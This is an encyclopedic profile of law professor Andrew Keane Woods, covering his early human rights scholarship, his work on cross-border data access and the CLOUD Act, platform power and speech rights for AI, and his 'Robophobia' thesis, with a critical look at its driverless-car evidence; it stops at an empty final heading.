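# Andrew Keane Woods: Legal Career, Work on Internet Regulation and "Robophobia"

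## Education, appointments and early research on human rights

Andrew Keane Woods is an American law professor who writes about the regulation of technology. Since 2025 he has been a professor of law and William M. Rains Fellow at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. He is known for arguing that governments can apply ordinary law to digital data and the companies that hold it, and for his work on "robophobia", his word for a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. For his first years as a scholar, before turning to technology, he wrote about genocide, war crimes and the courts that try them.

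### Training and posts

According to his July 2025 curriculum vitae, *Andrew Keane Woods CV*, Woods graduated in political science from Brown University in 2002, with an honors thesis on AIDS, the World Trade Organization and the right to health. He worked for two years at a literary agency, then went to Harvard Law School, where he edited the human rights journal and earned his law degree (J.D.) in 2007. According to an older CV, *Andrew Keane Woods* (2018), he spent the summer of 2004 in New Delhi editing draft legislation with the HIV/AIDS unit of a lawyers' group. The next summer he wrote memos for the American Civil Liberties Union on subjects including extraordinary rendition, the transfer of terrorism suspects between countries outside the normal legal process.

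Woods stayed at Harvard as a Hauser Fellow from 2007 to 2009, and with the law professor Ryan Goodman he designed and ran its International Law Workshop. From 2008 to 2011 he also held a Gates Scholarship at Cambridge, which awarded him a doctorate in politics and international studies in 2012. By then he had been back at Harvard for two years as a Climenko Fellow, a post for aspiring law professors who teach legal research and writing to first-year students while producing their own scholarship. Woods taught two further courses, one on corporate social responsibility with the law professor Jack Goldsmith and one on new media, film and the law. He also advised the makers of *War Don Don*, an Emmy-winning documentary about the Special Court for Sierra Leone.

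From 2012 to 2014, Woods held a postdoctoral fellowship in cybersecurity at Stanford, shared by the law school and the Center for International Security and Cooperation. He then became an assistant professor at the University of Kentucky, where he taught contracts, business law and a course on the regulation of big data until 2018.

The University of Arizona gave Woods tenure in 2018, a full professorship in 2019 and the Milton O. Riepe chair in 2022. He directed the law school's TechLaw Program for all of his seven years there and taught contracts, cybersecurity law and space law. His signature course was a technology law "lab", which he has since taken to Loyola. In the lab, according to *Who Decides What AI Decides*, Diane Krieger's profile of Woods for Loyola, a student briefs the class on a problem and everyone then acts it out as a hearing or a trial. One class sat as the jury in a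 murder case in which the only evidence was data from the couple's smart home, and acquitted the husband based on the refrigerator's temperature records.

Arizona also named Woods a Distinguished Research Scholar for 2022 to 2025. He was a visiting professor in Toronto in January 2022 and spent the spring of 2023 at the University of Copenhagen on a Fulbright Schuman Innovation Award. The University of Arizona's outdated directory page, *Andrew K Woods*, lists him as a professor in Tucson, with courses through spring 2025, but Loyola Law School announced him as a new member of its faculty for 2025–26.

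### Situations and bad actors

Woods published his first long article, *A Behavioral Approach to Human Rights* (2010), while he was still a doctoral student. It begins with two texts from the 1940s that explain atrocity differently. The Nuremberg tribunal, condemning the Nazi propagandist Julius Streicher in 1946, called his words a poison that he had injected into thousands of Germans. Two years later, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights described human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". The judgment treats persecution as the product of a social condition, whereas in the Declaration individuals choose how to act. Woods left open which view is truer in general. He argued that psychologists had shown that situations strongly affect conduct, often without people noticing, and that human rights lawyers had made very little use of this finding, concentrating instead on exposing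 and punishing violators.

He illustrated the alternative with the end of footbinding in China. Families may keep up a custom they privately dislike because each believes the others approve of it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Members of anti-footbinding societies publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and to marry their sons only to women with unbound feet. A hesitant family could now see what its neighbors really thought and know that it would not be alone in giving up the custom. Within a generation of the first societies, the practice had almost stopped. Woods found that the same mechanism can also encourage harm, as in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when radio broadcasts told Hutus that others like them were already at "work" killing Tutsis. The footbinding case does not test his theory because, as he granted, no one can isolate a single cause for the change.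 Families may also have learned about the harm and decided for themselves.

His dissertation, "A Social-Situational Approach to the Regulation of International Crimes", applied the point to criminal courts. By Krieger's account, it questioned whether large international tribunals were a wise response to civil war and genocide. Woods (2012) published the argument in *Toward a Situational Model for Regulating International Crimes*. He wrote that international criminal law aims to prevent atrocities, but its main tool is the trial, which comes afterwards and prevents further crimes only if it deters future offenders. Some forty years earlier, police forces in the United States and Britain had grown disenchanted with a similar approach and begun to address the places where crime happens as well as the people who commit it. New York, for instance, could install subway turnstiles that no one can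 jump instead of continuing to arrest people who jumped them.

The best-known of these theories, "broken windows", is that visible disorder invites crime. Woods had heard a version of it in Iraq in January 2008, when he interviewed the American colonel who commanded Camp Bucca, which held more than 20,000 detainees. The colonel picked chewed gum out of the gravel and said that once his soldiers' grooming slipped, abuse would follow. In his scholarship, Woods was more cautious, calling broken windows the most controversial of the situational theories. He cited a randomized trial in which physical changes, such as cleaning up abandoned warehouses, accounted for more of the fall in crime than arrests for petty offenses did.

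Woods cited research by the political scientist Barbara Harff to show that surroundings matter for genocide too. She had found that 36 of the 37 genocides between 1955 and 1997 took place in failed states. But there were 126 failed states in that period, so collapse alone could not explain the killing. One thing that distinguished the worst cases was the country's weak ties to the rest of the world. Outsiders might therefore be able to make atrocities less likely, for example by sending warnings to rebel groups that seemed ready to commit them, much as a sign warns thieves about cameras. If prevention worked this way, trials would no longer have to deter everyone and could concentrate on retribution, reconciliation or establishing the truth. The comparison with policing is weakest on enforcement, because a rebel commander has to believe that someone will act on the warning. The threat of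 a distant trial has the same problem.

### Psychic numbing

Around the same time Woods joined the psychologist Paul Slovic and three others in asking why bystanders do so little about mass killing. Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, gave the name psychic numbing to the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. Part of the explanation comes from the study of perception. The felt strength of a stimulus, ψ, tends to follow its physical size, φ, by the rule

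ψ = kφ^β

where k is a constant and β is usually less than one. With β at 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Lives seem to follow a similar curve, so that the difference between saving 87 people and saving 88 hardly registers. In one experiment people had to decide how many lives a medical institute must save to deserve a $10 million grant. When 15,000 people were at risk the median answer was 9,000. When 290,000 were at risk it rose to 100,000, as if each life had lost most of its value.

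But a flattening curve still rises, so it cannot by itself explain indifference. Other experiments suggest that feeling falls as the number of victims grows. In one, people who had just finished a psychology study could give up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl, gave more than twice as much as those who read about millions of hungry people. People gave less to Rokia when her story included the statistics. In a later Swedish experiment, donations fell when just one other named child appeared beside her.

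Slovic and colleagues concluded that governments should bind themselves in advance to act, rather than wait until they feel moved. For instance, ten deaths might automatically start a United Nations investigation, and a hundred might give the investigators greater powers. But giving away a few dollars is very different from deciding to send troops, and Slovic and colleagues also counted geopolitics and domestic politics among the reasons for inaction. Their remedy also depends on an accurate early count of the dead, which a government doing the killing will try to prevent.

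### Punishment and moral intuition

*Moral Judgments & International Crimes* (Woods, 2012) examines what happens when international courts punish as moral intuition demands. One of several concerns it raises is the reverse of numbing. Foreign governments that ignored a massacre may later judge one identifiable man and direct at him the outrage they never felt on behalf of the many victims.

Retributivism is the view that the guilty deserve punishment, whatever its effects. Woods noticed that defenders of international tribunals usually also argue that deserved punishment deters crime and reconciles enemies. They rely on the "utility of desert", a theory that Paul Robinson and John Darley devised for domestic law. According to this theory, people share strong intuitions about what wrongdoers deserve, and a legal system whose sentences match those intuitions earns moral credibility. Because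 of that credibility, people obey the law even when they have no strong feelings about an act.

Woods gave six reasons to doubt that the theory works in international courts, without challenging its use in domestic ones. An international court serves several communities at once, so it has no single set of intuitions to match. Its defendants have often followed the norms of the group around them, so the charge that they broke the community's rules makes little sense to their neighbors. The court also has to make peace and record history, not only punish. The other three reasons are that condemnation can crowd out thought about consequences, harden both sides of a conflict and encourage reliance on moral rules of thumb that fail in unfamiliar cases.

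His main example was Issa Sesay, who became interim leader of a rebel army late in Sierra Leone's civil war and persuaded his men to disarm. The Special Court for Sierra Leone then tried him and sentenced him to 52 years in prison, its harshest sentence. Woods wrote that many Sierra Leoneans thought Sesay's part in the peace should have greatly reduced or cancelled the sentence. If so, a punishment meant to express shared values lowered the court's standing with the people it hoped to influence. However, Woods's evidence for local opinion was thin. He cited interviews in *War Don Don*, the film he had advised on.

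Woods based the claim about outrage on experiments by psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov. Their subjects chose the same fine for a company that had done harm even when the fine would make it stop producing a useful vaccine. Woods proposed several ways to let anger subside or to set aside the question of what offenders deserve. Peace treaties could contain "sunrise clauses" that delay trials, and courts could revoke professional licenses instead of imposing prison terms. He also defended amnesties, which might be conditional on the recipient's public service.

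Three scholars responded in an online symposium, *VJIL Symposium*, in May 2012. Baron (2012), whose work the article drew on heavily, had no major criticisms. The law professor Jens David Ohlin (2012) disputed the article's starting point. He wrote that most judges and practitioners in the field are wary of retribution, and that sentences would be longer if they were not. He also argued that the experiments miss their target, because Robinson and Darley never expected individuals to weigh consequences; the benefits are supposed to come from the system as a whole. He warned that victims who see no punishment may take revenge themselves.

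Adil Haque, also a law professor, thought many of the reforms would leave a system that was no longer criminal, or no longer legal. Haque (2012) argued in *VJIL Symposium* that judges know law, not diplomacy, and that rules are meant to do better over time than case-by-case judgment.

Woods (2012) replied in *VJIL Symposium* that decisions about whom to indict and how long sentences should be are choices within criminal law. He doubted the prediction of revenge, since societies often ask victims for restraint without setting off a cycle of killing. He made a concession about the experiments, accepting that a tribunal can produce good consequences even if its individual judgments do not aim at them. He still thought the six problems together would probably outweigh the benefits, though neither side had data to check this estimate. Ohlin's objection weakens the laboratory evidence but not the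 Sesay example, because the theory itself makes a court's credibility with the public decisive.

### The move to technology

Technology had played a minor part in this research. The 2010 article discussed Egyptian protesters who used Facebook to discover how many others shared their views of the government. Woods's main shift toward technology came with the Stanford fellowship. According to the list of talks in a 2024 version of *Andrew Keane Woods CV*, he lectured almost entirely on human rights and international crimes up to April 2012. In February 2013 he spoke at RSA, a cybersecurity conference, and later that spring at Microsoft.

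Woods's work on internet regulation grew out of his work on human rights. Krieger reports that Woods, early in his career, traveled to human rights conferences in countries from India to Brazil, where he was often the only American in the room. Local lawyers and judges complained to him that American technology companies opened offices, gathered huge numbers of users and earned billions of dollars, then refused to comply with local law. Krieger doesn't date these conversations, but they fit Woods's next project, a report he wrote in 2014 and 2015 for the Global Network Initiative on reforming mutual legal assistance, the treaty process by which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. The foreign lawyers' complaint became the starting point of "Against Data Exceptionalism", his 2016 article on which country's law governs data. He still published occasionally on human rights,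 with an article in 2018 and a book chapter in 2021.

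## Who sets the rules online: governments, courts and companies

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a search warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft handed over the data it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails it had stored in Dublin. It argued that the law behind the warrant, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), did not reach data in other countries. Two judges ruled against the company, which appealed.

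While the appeal was pending, Woods (2016) argued in *Against Data Exceptionalism* that the problem was less novel than it looked. He rejected the view, which he called data exceptionalism, that ordinary rules of jurisdiction based on where people and things are cannot govern digital data because it is too unlike other property. Defenders of this view pointed out that data crosses borders instantly, a company can split one file among several countries, and users rarely know where their data is.

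### Is data different?

Woods replied that money has the same features. A customer who deposits two $5 bills does not expect those bills back. The bank mixes them with other people's money and may send them abroad, and the customer cares only that $10 is available on request. Courts have long had rules for deciding where intangible assets are located. They usually place a debt where the debtor lives, a trademark where its owner registered it and a share where the company is incorporated.

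Data is in one way an easier case, because it is also stored on physical drives in buildings that police can enter. Some American courts had already treated data as physical in insurance disputes. A federal appeals court found that a company had suffered physical damage to its property when a former employee broke into its system and deleted its files. Other courts disagreed, and Woods took the split as a sign that data is both physical and intangible. He thought the location of the data often matters less than the location of the company that controls it, because a government can seize a company's local offices or bank accounts until the company complies. Google had one office in 2004, but by 2016 it had 70, in more than 40 countries.

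Jennifer Daskal, a law professor at American University, was one of the scholars Woods was answering. In *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015), she granted that people and objects cross borders too, but argued that travelers choose their route and know they are entering another country's jurisdiction. An email between two Americans may pass through France without either of them knowing, so they have not chosen France or agreed to live by its laws.

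The evidence about email supports each of them in part. Computer scientists told the appeals court that it is impractical to scatter a small account across distant data centers, so one person's email generally stays in one region. That undercuts the idea that data is constantly moving. But Microsoft had picked Dublin because of the country code the customer entered when signing up, so the emails' stable location was a poor guide to whose law should apply.

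The comparison with banks is weaker on privacy. Woods relied on cases in which American courts ordered banks to produce records from foreign branches. Those cases mostly concerned a company's own records, as Microsoft's supporters pointed out and Daskal stressed. A court can order a bank to produce its transaction records, but it cannot get the contents of a customer's safe-deposit box that way, and emails look more like those contents. The government cited cases that went the other way, so the point was open. The money analogy doesn't resolve it, because showing that courts can determine where data is located doesn't establish how well they should protect it.

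### Whose law wins

Neither scholar accepted the simple tests that technology companies proposed. Microsoft wanted a government's right to demand data to depend on where the data was stored. Daskal objected that criminals could then choose a provider that stores data in an uncooperative country. Google and Facebook wanted it to depend on where the company had its headquarters, which would leave almost everything to the United States.

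Woods thought no single test was necessary. A state may have a claim because the data is in its territory, because the crime did harm there, or because the suspect, the victim or the company is one of its own. Several states often have a claim at once. Courts deal with these overlapping claims through conflict of laws, the rules for deciding which country's or state's law governs a dispute involving more than one.

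Under the approach Woods favored, a judge first asks whether the two countries' interests actually conflict. Suppose an American law sets security standards for email companies to encourage online business, and British police want a drug smuggler's messages from one of those companies. Handing over the messages would not discourage online business, so the countries' interests do not conflict. If they do, the judge weighs them. In one case, a court weighed the American interest in prosecuting tax fraud against the Swiss interest in business secrecy and ordered a company to produce documents held in Switzerland.

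Woods admitted that this weighing is unpredictable. It may also favor the court's own country. In most of the cases he described, an American court gave more weight to the American interest, although in one the court told two New York agencies to ask a Canadian judge for a bank's records. He hoped for reciprocity, since courts that respect foreign interests can expect foreign courts to do the same.

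Daskal doubted that judges should make these decisions. If American courts could order a company to produce emails stored in Ireland, then China or Russia could order one to produce a dissident's emails stored in the United States. She wanted Congress and the president to negotiate rules with a few like-minded countries. Other countries might later copy those rules. Both scholars rejected a worldwide treaty because getting broad agreement would mean accepting weak privacy protection.

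Other replies to Woods were mixed. In *Data Institutionalism* (2016), Clopton called the links Woods drew to older legal puzzles "a conceptual advance" before turning to criticism. Svantesson wrote in *Against 'Against Data Exceptionalism'* (2016) that Woods had failed to refute the view he attacked and had conflated different questions of jurisdiction.

### A British suspect's email

For most foreign police forces, the obstacle was American law. One of Woods's examples is a British man under investigation in Britain for unpaid taxes, whose Google account is stored in California. ECPA lets Google volunteer some information to the British police, such as when he last logged in, but forbids it to give them his emails without a warrant from an American judge. Woods called ECPA a "blocking statute", a law that stops people from complying with another country's demand for evidence, and a British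 court could not get around it by weighing the interests involved.

The police therefore have to use mutual legal assistance, a treaty process. They send a request up their chain of command to an official who can pass it to the US Department of Justice. An office there prepares the paperwork and forwards it to the federal prosecutor in Google's district. The prosecutor asks a judge for a warrant, and the judge checks that the request meets the American standard of probable cause. The FBI takes the warrant to Google, which reviews it and sends the emails back along the same chain.

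A presidential review group estimated in 2013 that this took ten months on average. Foreign requests to the department for computer records almost doubled from 1,160 in fiscal 2014 to 2,183 in fiscal 2015, and its backlog of foreign requests of all kinds passed 12,000. Many police officers never applied. In 2014 British authorities instead sent 22,103 requests directly to six American companies, and only a few percent of those requests seem to have produced the contents of messages.

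Woods argued that the delay was bad for privacy as well as for policing. Governments that cannot get evidence lawfully may raid a company's offices, spy on its users or make it store data locally, where surveillance is easier. He proposed that Congress let American companies answer foreign requests directly on four conditions:

- the data belongs to someone who is not an American citizen;
- the requesting state has a legitimate interest in the crime or counterterrorism case;
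- a judge or other independent official has approved the request;
- the process meets shared standards of due process and human rights.

### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

In July 2016 the appeals court ruled for Microsoft, holding that ECPA did not let American investigators compel companies to produce emails stored abroad. Two weeks later Woods and Daskal published an essay urging Congress to adopt the Justice Department's plan for cross-border requests. They had already proposed a framework together in November 2015, despite their theoretical differences. In June 2017 Woods testified before the House Judiciary Committee about data stored abroad. In the title of an essay published that month, he called removing ECPA's blocking features "the simplest cross-border fix".

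The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case on February 27, 2018. In March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court declared the case moot without deciding who was right.

The Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other governments so that companies can answer each side's orders directly. Under the agreement with Britain, police investigating the man with the Google account can ask a British judge for an order. If the judge approves it, the Home Office checks that it complies with the agreement and sends it to Google, which gives the emails to the British authorities. No American judge takes part, and the police do not have to show probable cause in the American sense. But the crime must be serious, with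 a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the order must name a specific account and rest on credible facts. It cannot target an American or anyone in the United States. If the man had moved to New York, the police would have to use mutual legal assistance instead.

These terms are close to the four conditions Woods had set, but the Act's structure follows Daskal's approach, because it helps only countries that the American government has approved. Woods had warned in 2016 against such a "club", predicting that excluded countries would take offense and might demand local storage. He still welcomed the bill in February 2018, in an essay with the law professor Peter Swire. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024, and the United States has also negotiated with Canada and the European Union. Police in countries without an agreement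 still have to use the old process.

### What courts owe other countries

Criminal evidence is only one cause of conflict between countries over the internet. In *Google v. Equustek*, a Canadian court ordered Google to remove a company's website from its search results worldwide because the company was selling products that infringed a Canadian firm's rights. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Google protested that one country was imposing its rules on everyone else.

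In *Litigating Data Sovereignty* (2018), Woods argued that courts can handle such cases with comity, the practice of giving weight to other countries' laws and interests. Comity sometimes calls for restraint, but it can also mean enforcing a foreign order. He wrote that comity does not forbid a court to issue an order with effects abroad but does require some limit on the order, and he compared three possible limits.

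A court could make Google remove the links only from its Canadian site, google.ca. That would achieve little, because Canadians could go to google.com. It could instead make Google hide the links from anyone in Canada, whichever version of the site they use. Woods preferred this option, although people can disguise their location. The court could also order removal everywhere except where that would conflict with another country's laws or interests. This protects the Canadian firm best, but a Canadian judge or Google would have to work out what every other country would object to. American courts decide whether such an order is enforced in the United States, and one in California ruled that the *Equustek* order conflicted with American law, though it ruled by default, without hearing arguments from both sides.

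Woods's deeper reason for deference was his belief that states that fail to compel a company to obey turn to controlling how its service works. A company can challenge an order in court, but if the state already has direct access to the servers, there may be no order to challenge. Woods thought courts and companies could make this worse outcome less likely by accommodating reasonable foreign demands.

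His examples support this only in part. A Brazilian judge blocked WhatsApp, which had nearly 100 million users there, after it failed to supply evidence in a criminal case. Woods wrote that compliance would have avoided the conflict. But he also described WhatsApp as unable to respond, and a company that cannot read its users' messages can comply only by redesigning its service, which would itself be a form of control. In China, Apple agreed to move the keys to its Chinese users' accounts to China, which does little to show that accommodating a government makes it ask for less.

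Woods anticipated the complaint that he was excusing repressive governments. He answered that Twitter can apply French hate speech law in France without anyone having to accept Chinese methods of control. He wrote that one could defend China's interest in regulating the internet at home while deploring its record on civil and political rights.

### Private power

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Woods and Jack Goldsmith published "Internet Speech Will Never Go Back to Normal" in *The Atlantic*. They argued that the United States was moving toward the monitoring and control of online speech, led by private companies rather than the government. They wrote that China had been largely right and the United States largely wrong in the long debate over freedom and control online. Critics read this as praise for Chinese censorship, and Woods and Goldsmith responded in *Lawfare* four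 days after the essay appeared. Woods had earlier defended national differences, which would allow China to set rules for China, but the essay went further by saying that China's view of what the internet needs was the better one.

The essay also drew attention to companies as rule-makers. Daskal had warned in *Borders and Bits* (2018) that multinational companies increasingly decide whose rules on privacy and speech apply around the world. In *Litigating Data Sovereignty*, Woods rejected the idea that states had given up sovereignty to technology companies, arguing that a government can always seize servers or block a service. His main complaint about the United States is now that its government has this power but does not use it. He told Krieger that Americans have accepted "a kind of digital feudalism" in which chief executives settle important questions about speech, privacy and discrimination.

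Woods has written about this private power in *Public Law, Private Platforms* (2023) and *The New Social Contracts* (2024). People accept a platform's terms by clicking on a form they have not read, and many contract scholars ask whether that click counts as consent. Woods is more interested in whether the contracts are good for society. He argues that rules deciding what billions of people see are rules for everyone, and that only the democratic process can legitimately make such rules. On this view, better consent forms would not solve the problem, because a user who understood every word would still have no say in the terms.

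### From religious objectors to AI

Legislatures that try to take back this power are limited by the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government restriction. Woods told Krieger that it is "a massive barrier to regulation", including laws meant to protect children online or deal with deepfakes. In *From Gods to Google* (2025), he and the law professors Rebecca Aviel, Margot Kaminski and Toni Massaro trace part of the barrier to cases about religion.

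In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a Colorado web designer objected on religious grounds to making wedding websites for same-sex couples, although state law prohibited businesses from discriminating by sexual orientation. The Supreme Court ruled for her on the basis of free speech rather than religious freedom. The ruling therefore mattered to companies with no religion, which can't claim a religious exemption but can claim a right to free speech if they can describe their business as expression.

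Technology companies soon did so in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the industry's challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The industry's lawyer, Paul Clement, cited *303 Creative* in his opening remarks to the Supreme Court. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts but made clear that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression.

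Algorithms carry out most of those choices. Woods thinks it is now a small step to giving speech rights to AI itself, an idea he calls "crazy". The Court has not taken that step. In *Moody* it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that a company that lets an AI system make its decisions might not be expressing anything.

The case for protecting what AI systems write can rest on the rights of the people who read it, even if machines have no rights, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court relied on the rights of mail recipients when it struck down a law that made Americans send in a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election has a similar interest in an answer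 that the government has not dictated. The company that built the chatbot can also argue that its staff made choices about what it should say, much as an editor does.

These arguments are harder to dismiss than the claim that a machine has its own rights, and they could block many of the same laws. A court could agree with Woods that AI has no right to speak and still strike down a rule about what chatbots may tell their users.

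## How "Robophobia" came to be written and what it argues

While urging governments to take power back from technology companies, Woods also argued that people should let machines make more decisions. In *Our Robophobia*, a February essay for the online magazine *Lawfare*, Woods (2020) announced a law review article on bias against "nonhuman decision-makers". He presented the draft at workshops at Harvard, the University of Arizona and Arizona State, the last of which his CV dates to September 2020 (Woods, 2021). He published the full argument as *Robophobia* in the *University of Colorado Law Review* (Woods, 2022).

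Woods wanted "Robophobia" to fill a gap in legal scholarship. In a footnote, he reports that a search of law journals for work on algorithmic bias returned more than 500 results, only one of which discussed human bias against algorithms. The count is rough, since such a search will mostly find articles about biased algorithms. Psychologists had studied human bias against algorithms for years, but Woods complained that law professors rarely cited them.

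Neither the essay, the article nor Krieger's profile explains what drew Woods to the subject. His earlier work suggests a motive, since he had argued that moral intuition is a poor guide to punishing war criminals and now criticized intuitions about machines on similar grounds. He also cites some of the same psychologists, including Slovic on how people perceive risk and Baron on whether patients trust computers. His move to Arizona may have mattered too. He arrived in 2018, the year an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and he uses the state's reaction as an example in both pieces. These links are inferences from the dates and footnotes.

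The word "robophobia" is older than Woods's article, though Krieger credits him with coining it. In 2015 Reason's *Veronique de Rugy on Regulatory Robophobia* introduced a column about "robophobes" who wanted to regulate new technology before it had done any harm. Woods cites a 2019 headline that uses the word. His contribution was to define the bias broadly and collect the evidence for it.

### Five forms of bias

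Woods uses "robot" to mean anything that takes over a decision from a person, whether it is a physical machine or software on a remote server. He sorts the bias against robots into five forms.

People expect better results from machines than from each other, and often expect perfection. They also expect better procedures. Some lawyers read European privacy law as giving people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, yet human judges can decide a case without giving reasons. People also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly. In a survey by the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same conduct, and awarded the victim more money. People trust machines less from the start, so a passenger who happily gets into a stranger's car may hesitate when the driver's seat is empty. They also make rules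 that favor humans by requiring a "human in the loop", someone who supervises or approves the machine's decisions.

Woods's examples range from hospitals to battlefields. In one 2018 survey, only 36 percent of patients said they would consent to robot-assisted surgery. In a later survey of lawyers, 31.1 percent said they used software to help find relevant documents in all or most of their cases, a task at which it can outperform human reviewers. Some examples fit the definition badly. A surgeon normally controls a surgical robot, so a patient who refuses one is not rejecting a nonhuman decider. Woods grants that his cases have different causes, but he groups them because he thinks they all lead people to misuse machines.

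### What the experiments found

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, people and a statistical model both predicted how well business school applicants would do as students. Each participant saw how the model had performed, how a person had performed, both or neither, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

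Woods overstates the result when he writes that people who see an algorithm err lose faith in it "almost completely", since some participants still chose the model. The experiments also show something narrower than a phobia because, as Woods acknowledges, people were willing to trust the model until they saw it fail. In a 2018 follow-up, the same three psychologists found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

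Other experiments had the opposite result. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. Participants moved their estimates further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. Experts were the exception, because they took less advice of any kind. Studies of blame also conflict. The judges in Rachlinski's study were harder on the self-driving car, but Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

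Woods cites the findings of Logg and Awad under "pro-machine bias", which he treats as a separate problem, but these findings also count against his claim that robophobia is "pervasive". Whether people favor machines or distrust them seems to depend on the task, their own expertise and whether they have watched the machine fail. Loyola Law School now says he studies why people accept algorithms in some areas and fear them in others, which fits the evidence better than a general phobia does.

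### Explaining the bias without excusing it

Woods considers seven explanations for robophobia and finds that none justifies the harm this bias causes. Fear of the unfamiliar ought to fade with use, as it did with refrigerators, but Dietvorst's participants trusted the model less after seeing it perform. People are opaque too, since they often hide their real reasons or do not know them. Someone who fears losing control to a machine has still chosen to give up that control, like a nervous flyer who boards a plane. Disgust at robots that look almost human is irrelevant to how well they make decisions, and overconfidence in human skill is itself a mistake. Woods answers fears of mass unemployment with a 2019 research survey that concluded automation would probably displace fewer than 15 percent of jobs in the near future. That forecast predates today's AI systems and is now weak support.

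The remaining explanation is that people are gambling on a near-perfect answer. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti (2020) found that people choose the method they think more likely to give one, even if it does worse on average. Woods calls this "hardly sensible", but whether it is sensible depends on what the answer is for. Suppose a model always misses by 10 points, while a human forecaster is exactly right one time in ten and otherwise misses by 30. The human's average error is 27 points, so the model is the better choice if every point of error costs money. But if only an exact answer wins a prize, the human is the better choice, because the model never gives one.

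### Compared with what?

Woods proposes judging a machine by comparing the risk of using it with the risk of not using it. In the 2020 essay, he likened people who look only at a machine's failures to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk. He cites evidence that algorithms for bail decisions could let courts jail many fewer people without making the public less safe, and could also reduce racial bias.

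Such a comparison needs a measure of success, and Woods accepts that choosing one is a matter of policy. A car that never went faster than five miles an hour might be very safe, but nobody would use it. Researchers have also shown that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score cannot all be met at once. Someone has to choose a definition before an algorithm can apply it, whereas a human judge can leave the choice vague. He concludes that policymakers who do not want to state their goal should not use an algorithm.

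Woods would sometimes accept a machine that is worse than a person if it is likely to improve quickly. In the essay, he cited a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars in the United States when they are 10 percent better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are 75 percent better, would save hundreds of thousands of lives. In the article, he went further and defended releasing cars that perform 20 percent worse than people.

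How soon driverless cars would make up for early deaths depends on how quickly they improve. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars replaced all others and caused 20 percent more deaths, they would kill an extra 8,000 people a year. If they became twice as safe as human drivers after two years, they would then save 20,000 lives a year and make up the loss within ten months. If the improvement took ten years, making up the loss would take another four. Woods agrees that the time period matters. His argument also requires that the cars learn something on public roads that they could not learn in simulation or on a test track, and even then the later improvement would not help the people killed in the early years.

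Woods argues that preferring a human to a machine affects other people, so it is more than a personal choice. He imagines a man called Alfred who likes human doctors, drives himself because he overrates his own skill, and approves bank loans by intuition. Alfred's child, other road users and the bank's shareholders all bear some of the consequences. Woods would let patients choose a less accurate human surgeon for themselves, but he objects when the same preference keeps safer self-driving cars off public roads.

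### The driverless-car evidence

Woods's leading example is cars, but some of the numbers he used do not support his argument. Tesla reported one crash or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot, its semi-autonomous system, switched on. The national figure was one crash for every 492,000 miles. The ratio is about 6.8, which Woods rounded to seven times fewer crashes.

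The comparison favors Autopilot because drivers use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and because Teslas are newer than the average car. Woods partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that the truest comparison would be with new cars of similar value and performance, for which he had no statistics. But Tesla also reported one crash for every 1.92 million miles in its own cars with Autopilot off. Compared with that figure, Autopilot's advantage falls from a factor of 6.8 to about 1.7, before adjusting for the type of road. The Autopilot figure also covers a human and a machine driving together, a combination that Woods elsewhere ranks as potentially the most dangerous.

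His account of the Uber crash is weaker still. He repeated an early police view that no driver, human or machine, could have avoided it. But in 2019, more than two years before the article appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at her phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention and criticized Uber's safety practices.

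Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests after this death. Woods contrasted the one death with the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in the state that year. By his own standard, he should have compared rates. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles. A single death cannot establish a rate, but it was a reason to investigate. The governor also stopped only one company's tests, much as a state might suspend one dangerous driver's license.

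Stronger evidence from driverless cars came after the article. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates*, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the company's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo was studying its own product, and the mileage was too small to measure deaths alone, but the results support Woods's view that a driverless car can be much safer than a human driver. Woods, who rides in a Waymo every week, complained to Krieger of a "serious effort" to shut the company down in San Francisco after one of its cars killed a cat.

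### Reasons for caution

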